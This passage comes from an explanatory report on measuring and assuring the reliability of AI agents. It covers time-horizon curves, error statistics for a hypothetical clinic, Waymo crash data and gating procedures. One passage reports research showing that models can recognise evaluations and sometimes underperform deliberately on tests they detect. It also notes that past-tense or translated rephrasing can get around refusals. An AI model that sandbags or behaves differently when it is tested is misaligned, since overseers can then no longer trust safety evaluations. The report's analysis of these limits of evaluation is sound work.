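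Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one parameter fewer. A constant hazard would arise if tasks consisted of many small steps that must all succeed, which is the product rule again, and it would suggest that agents rarely recover from mistakes. People did not follow the pattern. They completed half of the tasks that take an hour and a half, which implies 0.4% at 12 hours, yet they still completed more than 20%. (Ord gives the prediction at 12 hours as 6.25%, which halves the rate at each doubling instead of squaring it, so the gap is wider than he reports.)

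The model also implies that, if the hazard keeps falling at a steady pace, the 99% horizon will reach a given length about six doublings after the 50% horizon does. Ord estimated this delay at about four years, when horizons were doubling every seven months. With METR's January 2026 estimate of a 131-day doubling time, the delay would be a little over two years. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, but has measured this only for success rates up to 80%.

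### Hamilton's refit and Ord's change of view

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change as a task goes on:

chance of success = e^(−(t ÷ s)^k)

Here, s sets the scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the task if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model. In his February 2026 post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that this was strong evidence against his earlier model. He reports that k clusters around 0.6 for the models and is about 0.37 for people.

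A falling hazard sounds reassuring, but it makes the conversion to high reliability worse. If the 50% horizon stays the same and the hazard falls over time, more of the failures must come early, so the agent does better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. The conversion becomes:

horizon at p = (ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5))^(1 ÷ k) × the 50% horizon

With k at 0.7, an illustrative value, the 99% horizon falls from 14 minutes to about 2. The table below shows how much the choice of curve matters. Every row assumes a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The two rows for METR's curve use different slopes, and the 0.6 slope is for Opus 4.6.

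| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.7 | 3.2 hours | 2.3 minutes | 5 seconds |
| METR's curve, β = 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| METR's curve, β = 0.6 | 1.6 hours | 27 seconds | 0.6 seconds |

The longest 80% horizon is about three times the shortest, while the longest 99.9% horizon is about 140 times the shortest. Better data at 50% and 80% can determine the curve's slope but not its form. Hamilton found that METR's curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, yet their 99% horizons differed by a factor of 20. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

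### Why the curve cannot show what happens within a task

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that no horizon curve like Hamilton's can establish that agents become safer as they get further into a task. Hamilton's result seems to show this effect, which might occur because agents have understood the problem by the later stages.

METR's curve can mislead because METR compares different tasks of different lengths and never follows one task as it gets longer. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a constant 1% chance of failure per minute (the hazard), and half are hard, with a constant 10% chance. Among very short tasks, the average hazard is 5.5% per minute. At 60 minutes, nearly all the successes are on easy tasks, so the hazard computed from the combined curve is close to 1%. A reader could wrongly conclude that the agent improves during a task. Ord had raised this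 possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao shows that if tasks differ in difficulty, METR's curve with slope β can come from any within-task shape k that is at least as large as β. A slope of 0.8 therefore fits a falling, constant or rising hazard equally well, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them. In one simulation, Zhao gave every task a constant hazard, and the Weibull fit still returned a shape of 0.53.

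Repeated runs can show whether the hazard is constant, rising or falling during a task. If it is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. If the hazard rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so two successes at the one-hour task are as likely as one success at a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the matching task is longer than two hours. In Zhao's model, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the original, so comparing the curve for single runs with the curve for pass^2 (success in both of two runs) gives k.

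Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data, with 170 and 228 tasks. For the typical leading model in the newer release, two successes were about as likely as one success at a task 1.4 times as long, which points to a rising hazard. No model in either release showed a clearly falling hazard. In the older release, the estimates clearly pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times. The evidence from the newer release is less clear, because none of its ten leading models showed a clear rise when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

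These results depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm:

- Repeated runs of a task must be independent. A shared fault in the testing system would make runs agree and create the appearance of a rising hazard. Zhao's check for such faults would usually miss a modest one.
- The mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length, and METR's curve must have the right form.
- A two-hour task must behave like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. Without this, the same numbers could mean only that long tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

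The last assumption matters most to an operator. Splitting a long job into short ones with a fresh start each time should reduce errors if the hazard rises within a task, but it might achieve little if long tasks are just harder. Zhao's paper is also a recent preprint by a single author, who used AI assistants for much of the mathematics and reports checking the proofs personally.

### Why METR reports no 99% horizon

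METR does not publish a 99% horizon. In a note on the limits of its method, METR explains that fitting one would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. If the tasks in a band were too alike, the test might leave out the kinds of task that the agent fails in real use. The whole suite had about 230 tasks, ranging in length from one second to 30 hours.

The share of tasks that are broken or wrongly graded would also need to be far below 1%. If correct work is marked wrong on 2% of tasks, the estimated 99% horizon of every model is zero. Tasks on which agents succeed 99% of the time would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time.

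Agents may not have a 99.9% horizon, because they sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial. METR tried a version of its curve in which success never exceeds 99.5%, however short the task. It based this ceiling loosely on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in 100 to 200 attempts. If an agent has such a ceiling, shortening its tasks can't make it 99.9% reliable, and the operator needs another way to catch the remaining errors.

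*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to distrust extrapolation. It refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve that doesn't assume difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty for the models hardly changed. Three of the four 99% horizons in the table above fall inside this range, so cutting a task from 30 minutes to 2 may improve an agent's reliability much less than the curves behind those horizons predict.

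### Experiments that count the steps

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building tasks whose length they control. Zhao cites several such experiments, which score errors step by step or vary the length of the same task, including one by Sinha and colleagues in *The illusion of diminishing returns*. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) describes a large one, with nine models and 10,664 attempts. In four kinds of task, the models kept account balances up to date, tracked a variable, applied a series of edits to a short text, or followed a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next. A program could check the answer at every step, so no human or AI judge was needed.

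The hidden chain produced the steepest fall. Seven of the nine models succeeded every time with 2 links. The table shows three of them.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on every chain of up to four links, 87% of chains with 8 links, and 13% of chains with 16. Mittal argues that success generally follows the product rule, which fitted better than two alternatives in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But this model's success rate fell much more steeply than the rule predicts. A rate of 87% over 8 links implies 98.3% per link, and therefore about 76% over 16 links. Either the chance of failing rises along the chain or the model reaches some limit. In both cases, a buyer who tested the model only on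 short chains would overestimate its reliability on longer ones.

Mittal also reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long attempts to 44% in the last third, and describes this as a rising hazard. The drop is weaker evidence of a rising hazard than it looks, because a hazard counts only first failures, while these averages include steps taken after an error. A model that gets one account balance wrong may report wrong balances from then on, even if it makes no new mistakes. The figures do show that the models rarely recovered.

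Some scaffolds shorten the text by dropping earlier turns, often to save money. When Mittal did this while keeping the number of steps the same, success fell faster as tasks got longer. When the model received all the steps at once, success fell at about the same rate as in the normal format. So in these tasks, long text was not the main cause of failure, and shortening it removed information the model needed.

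The models were mostly small or old by late 2026, and the tasks were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The projections to real benchmarks are also unsound. Mittal uses an average success rate of 0.61 per step to predict 42% success over 8 steps, but the product rule gives 2%. The design is more useful. Operators can copy it by running an agent on 5, 10, 20 and 40 linked cases from their own work and plotting the results.

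### Using a published horizon

Horizons are most useful for tracking progress and for comparing models whose horizons are far apart. METR's confidence intervals have usually run from about half the estimate to about double it, so a model with a 20% longer horizon than another may not be better. A horizon can also help rule out an agent for a job. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours on similar work can't be expected to do day-long jobs unsupervised.

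Approving an agent based on its horizon is much harder to justify. The figure comes mostly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic grading. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because the models misread the screen. Like a single accuracy figure, a horizon does not measure how severe the failures are.

AI models appear to be reliable only on much shorter tasks in real work than in METR's tests. Naam reports that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's tasks. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the material might be up to ten times faster. A bank clerk who settles a refund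 in ten minutes has years of context, so the same job may take much longer on METR's scale.

The step arithmetic remains useful even when the horizon isn't. An operator can list the irreversible steps in a job and reduce their number. Cutting them from ten to two allows about five times the error rate on each step for the same overall risk. Checks between steps, such as taking a vote across several runs of each step, can stop a mistake before it affects the next one. The operator can establish whether the remaining error rate is below the limit only by counting errors on the job itself.

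## Showing that serious errors are rare

If an agent makes no serious errors in 100 independent test cases, its true rate of serious errors could be as high as 3%. The invented clinic tolerates 1 serious error per 10,000 renewals, a rate 300 times lower. To show that its agent stays under that limit, the clinic needs about 30,000 cases without a serious error, or seven months of renewals. It needs more if its grader misses some errors or if many of the cases are alike.

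### The rule of three

Suppose an agent makes serious errors at a true rate p, and its errors on different cases are independent. The chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the number of clean cases needed:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for a small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Rearranging it gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3 ÷ n after n clean cases. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this rule of three for medical studies in 1983. For the clinic's limit, the exact figure is 29,956 cases.

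The 95% means that an agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit would pass the test only 5% of the time. The chance that a passing agent's true rate is below the limit also depends on what the clinic knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

An agent that makes one serious error during the test can still be shown to be below the limit, but the test needs more cases. If λ is the expected number of errors, n × p, the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−λ) × (1 + λ). This falls to 5% when λ is 4.74, so the clinic needs 47,400 cases. The table continues the calculation and shows how often a good agent would pass.

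| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 5 | 105,100 | 57% | over 99% |
| 11 | 182,100 | 79% | over 99% |

An agent whose serious error rate is half the clinic's limit would still fail the 30,000-case test 78% of the time. For it to have about an 80% chance of passing, the clinic would need to test it on more than three and a half years of renewals. An agent with an error rate far below the limit could be tested on far fewer cases.

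The clinic has to choose a row before it starts the test. If it plans for 30,000 cases with no errors, sees one error and then extends the test to 47,400 cases, an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit gets a second chance to pass. This raises its overall probability of passing from 5% to 7.6%.

### Missed errors and similar cases

The calculation assumes that the grader notices every serious error. If the grader misses 20% of them, the clinic sees errors at only 80% of the true rate and needs 37,500 clean cases (30,000 ÷ 0.8).

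The clinic can measure the grader's miss rate by planting known errors among the cases. If the grader catches 40 of 50 planted errors, its estimated miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could be nearly a third. Allowing for that raises the number of cases needed to about 44,000. The planted errors also have to resemble the agent's own. If the grader never recognises one kind of error, such as a dose that last week's kidney test showed was no longer right, grading more cases won't reveal it.

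Repeated runs of the same task add less information than new tasks. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

effective number of cases = number of runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. Suppose the clinic runs 6,000 renewals five times each and the outcomes correlate at 0.8. The divisor is 4.2, so the 30,000 runs count as about 7,100 independent cases. If no serious errors occur, the clinic can conclude only that the error rate is below about 4.2 per 10,000. To get the equivalent of 30,000 independent cases, it would need to run 25,200 different renewals five times each. That takes 4.2 times as much computing as running 30,000 renewals once each, but uses only 16% fewer renewals. Kaur warns that the correction is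 approximate when errors are rare and recommends a fuller statistical model for the final bound.

Similar cases also reduce the effective sample size, even when the agent runs each one only once. If the 30,000 renewals come from 7,500 patients with four each, and outcomes for the same patient correlate at 0.5, they count as 12,000 independent renewals.

Developers' reports can leave out the information needed for this correction. In one example from Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The testers drew five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card didn't report how many of those were bad. A reader can estimate the share of risky prompts (between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of bad responses, which is the rate users would encounter.

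### What a clean result can prove

Kaur also asks how far one test result should shift belief between two possible failure rates, a worrying rate and a rate half as high. The likelihood ratio measures this shift by comparing how probable the result is under each rate. The table gives the ratio for a test of 520 prompts, the number in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

| Worrying rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
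|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the worrying rate |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.9 times towards the worrying rate |

A clean result is informative when failures are common, because it is surprising, but nearly any model would get one when failures are rare. A clean result and a failure are equally strong evidence when the failure rate is about 0.69 ÷ n, where n is the number of prompts. For 520 prompts, that rate is about 1 in 750. Below it, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

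Kaur claims that a clean sheet outweighs a failure when the worrying rate is above the crossing point, but the two results point in opposite directions only when that rate is also below twice the crossing point. At a higher worrying rate, such as 1 in 100, the model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also reassuring, though less so than a clean sheet.

For the clinic's 30,000 cases, the crossing point is about 1 in 43,000. A clean test would be 4.5 times as likely at half the limit as at the limit itself. Exactly one serious error would still be 2.2 times as likely at the lower rate, but the clinic could no longer rule out a rate of up to 1.6 per 10,000, so the agent would fail the test. The clinic should investigate that error whatever its statistical weight, because a reproducible failure proves that the agent can fail in that way, a possibility that no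 number of clean cases could rule out.

Stronger conclusions require larger tests. Kaur calculates that, at the clinic's rate, a tenfold shift requires about 46,000 clean cases and a hundredfold shift about 92,000. How large a shift a clinic should require depends on how much worse a wrong release would be than a needless delay.

Public safety tests are far smaller. The eight that Kaur examined had between 250 and 2,100 items, and a model that fails once in 10,000 attempts would complete the largest without failing 81% of the time. These tests are large enough to detect failures that occur about once in 100 attempts.

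### Whether results carry over from test to use

The first two of Kaur's three conditions for relying on a test are that it has enough cases and that the cases represent real use. Kaur compared prompts from two well-known safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

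The clinic can avoid much of this problem by testing on its own past renewals, but it can still bias the test by how it selects them. Suppose 2% of renewals involve patients who have just left hospital, and the clinic drops them from the test because their records are incomplete. If the agent makes a serious error on 1% of these renewals, those errors alone amount to 2 per 10,000 renewals, twice the limit, and the test misses all of them. The clinic also has to restore each record to its state on the day of the decision, since a later note may reveal the answer.

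Kaur's third condition is that good behaviour carries over to situations outside the test. A model may refuse a harmful request in its usual wording but comply when someone rephrases it in the past tense or translates it into another language. Similarly, the clinic's agent could learn to spot a cancelled drug in one hospital's standard letter but still miss one in another hospital's scanned letter.

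A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both Gemini and people did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, not that they do so unprompted or act on it. But Kaur cites other research in which models deliberately underperformed on tests they had detected. If an agent is more careful when a case looks like a test, a clean result overstates how safe it is in use, and a larger test of the same kind will not correct the error.

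### Why engineers gave up on proof by testing

Software engineers faced the same problem in the early 1990s, with much lower limits on failure rates. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered targets such as one failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets that target takes 3 billion hours of running without a failure, or about 340 years on 1,000 computers at once. They argued that the obvious shortcuts also fail. Engineers can fix faults as they appear and project the improvement forward, but they have to project far beyond their data. They can also run several separately written programs and multiply the failure rates, but this works only if the programs fail independently, and showing independence at such low rates takes as much testing as testing the failure rate directly.

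Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an engineer has no prior reason to favour any failure rate and sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run another 1,000 hours without failing is only about 50%. On the same assumption, after 30,000 renewals without a serious error, the clinic's agent would have a 37.5% chance of getting through the next year's 50,000 without one. Any greater confidence has to come from evidence other than the test.

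The argument came up again with self-driving cars. Americans have about one road death per 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, according to RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016). A hundred cars driving day and night would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, concluded that test-driving alone can't provide this evidence before the cars are released.

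Showing that a fleet is slightly better than people takes even longer. RAND estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, according to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). Human drivers would have about 54 fatal accidents over that distance, and the safer fleet about 44. The fleet's count would typically vary by 6 or 7 either way by chance, so even 5 billion miles is only just enough to detect the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* adds that such estimates rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. If there are no crashes, the usual formula wrongly gives a margin of error of zero.

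Testing is more practical for the clinic because a limit of 1 in 10,000 is lenient by these standards, and an agent can work through past cases in parallel without endangering anyone. Most of the effort goes into establishing the right answer for each case. At five minutes each, 30,000 renewals would take a pharmacist 2,500 hours. A limit a hundred times stricter would require 3 million cases without a serious error, or 60 years of the clinic's renewals, which would make testing as impractical as it was for Butler and Finelli.

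### What Waymo's miles establish

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered the distance that RAND calculated. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's public safety data. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 3 such crashes instead of 58. The 95% upper bound for 3 events is 7.8, which is 13% of 58, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

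Peer-reviewed work supports the method. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons by Kusano and colleagues, who include Waymo researchers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The second, published in 2025, is the latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites for its crash rates. It covered 56.7 million miles and separated crashes into 11 types. The reduction was largest for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

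The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The researchers had to judge which crashes were police-reportable, because companies report scrapes that most drivers would not. There were 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

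There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same city streets. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. RAND's figure of 275 million miles was based on there being no deaths, and Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, but that is an inference. The clinic would make the same kind of inference if it measured moderate errors and assumed that serious errors were equally well controlled. It would need only 1,500 clean cases to show that moderate errors were within its limit of 20 per 10,000, but the assumption about serious errors would be reasonable only if both kinds had the same causes.

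Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, and its cities get little snow. It also pools many software versions, so it cannot show that the current one is as safe as the average. The result can't be assumed to hold for other companies' cars, because nobody can calculate their crash rates without the mileage, which those companies do not publish.

For an operator deciding whether to release an agent, the most important fact is that Waymo gathered these miles after release, with cars that were already carrying passengers or driving empty on public roads. Waymo had to base its decision to release them on other evidence, and it says it still approves each new version through a separate safety process. The record therefore doesn't refute Kalra and Paddock.

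### Testing the dangerous cases more heavily

Suppose 5% of the clinic's renewals involve drugs such as insulin or blood thinners, and only these can lead to a serious error. The clinic then needs to show that the agent errs on fewer than 1 in 500 of them, since 5% of 1 in 500 is 1 in 10,000. By the rule of three, that takes 1,500 error-free cases instead of 30,000.

The saving depends entirely on assuming that the other 95% are harmless. If the clinic has no evidence for that, it also needs 28,500 clean ordinary cases, which brings the total back to 30,000. If it has good reason to believe that errors in ordinary renewals account for at most a tenth of the limit, about 1,700 high-risk cases are enough.

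When the clinic sees errors, it has to weight them by how common each group is in real work:

overall rate = sum of (share of the group in real work × error rate in the group)

Two errors in 2,000 high-risk cases are a rate of 10 per 10,000 in that group. If high-risk drugs make up 5% of renewals, the estimated overall rate is 0.5 per 10,000. If they make up 10%, it is 1 per 10,000, which is the limit. The clinic must also define the groups using information it has before the test. It can't define a high-risk group from the agent's failures and then use the same failures to estimate the rate.

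Pan and colleagues place this kind of testing in an older engineering tradition of using harsher conditions to make rare, severe failures happen sooner. For an agent, those conditions might be contradictory records or broken tools. An operator who doesn't know how often such conditions occur in real work can't convert the number of failures in testing into a real-world failure rate.

In a related approach, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Waymo reports that its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A few dozen such crashes can be more informative than millions of uneventful miles, if the simulated drivers behave like real ones and future crashes resemble past ones.

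### Searching for failures

The clinic can pay skilled testers to look for a serious error instead of drawing cases at random. Kaur shows that finding none can be strong evidence, depending on how likely the search is to find a failure in an unsafe agent and how likely it is to find one in an acceptable agent.

If a search has a 90% chance of finding nothing when the agent is acceptable and a 10% chance when it is unsafe, one unsuccessful search multiplies the odds that the agent is acceptable by nine. At the clinic's rate, random testing would need about 44,000 clean cases to shift the odds by the same factor from an error rate at the limit to one at half the limit. If the chances are 90% and 85%, even five unsuccessful searches multiply the odds by only about 1.3. A team that can break any agent provides no evidence by failing once, because the failure was equally unlikely for a safe agent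 and an unsafe one. The share of agents a team has broken in the past is therefore a poor measure of its value.

The clinic can estimate the first probability with a positive control, a version of the agent with a known flaw. For example, it could cut off one copy's access to hospital letters and measure how often testers find the resulting errors. The second probability is harder to estimate because that requires an agent already known to be acceptable. Both estimates are useful only if the real agent's flaws are as easy to find as the planted ones. Kaur adds that a tester's whole search counts as one trial, even if it included a hundred prompts, because each attempt built on the last.

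A search also cannot produce an error rate, because testers may find a failure that occurs only with a combination of drugs no patient will ever take, or not think to test for one that happens every week. After the clinic fixes a failure, it needs new cases to check the fix, since the agent may now handle only the example the testers found.

### Extrapolating from the worst outputs

An agent may have come close to a serious error on some cases without making one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near misses to predict failures at a larger scale. For each question in a test, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, either by running it many times or by reading the probabilities from the model directly. They then convert each probability p to a score:

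score = −ln(−ln(p))

The researchers take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of questions that score at least as high. According to statistical theory, these points will often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to larger numbers of questions.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has a 0.1% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. If p is that chance, −ln(p) has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will have about a 5% chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 13%.

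Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The clinic would care more about the chance of any bad output during a whole deployment, and forecasts of that chance from 1,000 questions were off by a factor of about 20 on average. Forecasts that inaccurate could warn of a serious problem but couldn't show that an agent is under the limit rather than at twice the limit.

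The method also assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source, and that risk rises smoothly from ordinary questions to the worst. An agent's errors may not follow that pattern. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's errors repeatable, so an agent might always fail on one rare kind of record and never on any other. If the test contains no such record, there are no near misses to extrapolate from. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they studied single answers, some of them to multiple-choice questions, so their results may not hold for an agent that takes forty steps.

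### Counting earlier evidence

The clinic may already have evidence from another clinic or from an earlier version of the agent. If it has 10,000 clean cases from the same agent doing the same work, it needs only 20,000 more. If it has 20,000 clean cases from an older version and counts them at half weight, it also needs 20,000 more. But the half weight is a judgement, and the right weight could be zero, since a new version can fail on cases the old one handled well.

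Prior belief can matter more than the test. Suppose the agent's true rate is either at the clinic's limit or at half of it. The vendor gives odds of 9 to 1 that it is the lower rate, and a sceptical pharmacist gives odds of 1 to 9. After 30,000 clean cases, both should multiply their odds by 4.5. The vendor is then 98% sure of the lower rate, while the pharmacist is 33% sure. Both calculations are correct, so a report that claims high confidence after a test of this size should state the prior odds and the reasons for them.

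## Stopping errors before they take effect

Suppose the clinic's test shows its agent makes 1 serious error per 1,000 renewals. That is 50 a year, ten times the limit. The clinic could wait for a better model, or it could stop at least 45 of the 50 errors before they reach a patient. To stop them, it could restrict what the agent can do. It could also add checks, such as holding back doubtful cases, comparing several runs of the agent, or having a person review the work. Different checks often miss the same errors, so the clinic can't assume a second check will catch what the first missed.

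### Holding back doubtful cases

Abstention means that the agent, or a gate in the scaffold, passes a case to a person instead of acting on it. Suppose an agent would get 20 of 1,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 2%. If a gate defers 300 cases that include 17 of the errors, the remaining 700 contain 3 errors, a rate of 0.43%. A gate that deferred 300 cases at random would catch about 6 errors and leave the rate at 2%. The entire reduction therefore depends on how well the gate's score separates the cases the agent gets wrong from those it gets right.

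But staff must then handle 300 cases, including 283 that the agent had right, and staff make errors too. If the clinic's gate released 70% of renewals and the agent just met its limit on those, the agent would make 3.5 serious errors a year. Staff would make 3 more on the deferred renewals at their usual rate of 2 per 10,000. The total of 6.5 is better than today's 10, but the deferred cases are probably harder than average, so staff may exceed their usual error rate on them.

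An agent's stated confidence is often a poor score for deciding which actions to let through, although training for calibrated confidence can improve it. Asking the model to decide when to act is not reliable either. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had models follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether an assistant should speak or stay silent. When the small model Qwen3-8B answered directly, it spoke at 99% of the points where it should have stayed silent. When it reasoned first, that fell to 23%, but the share of useful interventions it missed rose from 3% to 58%. Reasoning had the opposite effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which spoke more often when it should have stayed silent (73%, up from 47%) and missed fewer useful interventions (19%, down from 31%). Adding "think before you act" to an agent's instructions could therefore shift the balance between the two mistakes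 in either direction.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

An operator who tries many thresholds on past cases and keeps the best one will tend to pick a lucky one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, give a procedure that accounts for this:

1. Choose a tolerable error rate α for released cases and an acceptable chance δ of approving a threshold that breaks it. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
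2. For each threshold, count the released cases n and the errors among them. Compute the p-value, which is the chance of seeing that few errors or fewer if the true error rate were α.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and move to looser ones for as long as the p-value is no more than δ. Stop at the first failure. Any threshold that passed can be used.

With 3 errors in 700 released cases and a tolerance of 1%, the p-value is 8.1%. The threshold passes if the operator accepts a 10% chance of a mistaken approval, but fails at 5%. The observed error rate of 0.43% is only modest evidence that the true rate is below 1%.

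Testing the thresholds in a fixed order removes the need to correct for the number of thresholds. If the operator tested 20 thresholds in no particular order, the simplest correction would require a p-value of 0.5% or less, and this one would fail. But the first threshold also has to release enough cases. With a tolerance of 1% and δ at 10%, even a threshold with no errors needs 230 released cases to pass.

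The guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same population as the test cases and that the cases are independent. It covers the average error rate over all released cases, so the rate for one drug or one hospital's patients could be much higher. It also doesn't reduce the amount of evidence a strict limit requires, so the clinic would still need about 30,000 renewals released by the gate without a serious error.

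Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, apply the same idea to a workflow in which one model answers and a second scores the answer and gives feedback. The first model can revise its answer up to ten times. The operator has to choose a passing score and a limit on attempts. Experts judge a sample of the answers that passed, and the procedure approves only combinations of passing score and attempt limit that demonstrably stay under the error limit. It then selects the approved combination that releases the most answers. If it approves none, people handle every case.

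Cho and Sun tested this on questions about companies' financial reports, allowing at most 5% of released answers to be wrong. The first model was right on 54% of its first attempts and 89% of its tenth attempts, so releasing every answer would have broken the limit. The procedure released answers to an average of 2.50% of new questions when it had 1,000 judged answers, and 24.17% when it had 5,000. In both cases, about 1.20% of the released answers were wrong.

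The average rose almost entirely because the procedure approved a rule more often, not because the workflow gradually took on more work. With 1,000 judged answers, the procedure approved a rule in 3 of 30 repetitions and sent every question to people in the other 27. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29 of 30. That rule required a perfect score from the second model and released a quarter of the questions. The extra judgements provided enough evidence to use the workflow but did not improve it.

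There are two reasons for caution about these figures. The 1.20% error rate is 3 wrong answers out of 250, and every repetition used the same new questions. The expert judgements came from the benchmark's answer key and a corrected grading program, so the study doesn't show how well the procedure works when real experts disagree.

The study does show the danger of relying on a model's scores without checking them. Cho and Sun also tried six rules that released an answer after three or five high scores in a row. Four exceeded the 5% limit, with error rates between 5.72% and 8.17%, and the other two released answers to at most 1.30% of the questions. On a harder set of questions, 13% of the answers that scored at least 0.90 on the first attempt were wrong, compared with 25% of those that first reached that score on a later attempt. Retrying until an answer passes a check can therefore select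 wrong answers that the check fails to catch.

Showing that an agent's error rate is below a limit takes far more evidence when the true rate is only slightly below it. In a simulation by Cho and Sun, 600 judged answers were enough when the true error rate was 5 percentage points below the limit, but 16,300 were needed when it was 1 point below.

### A gate on each command

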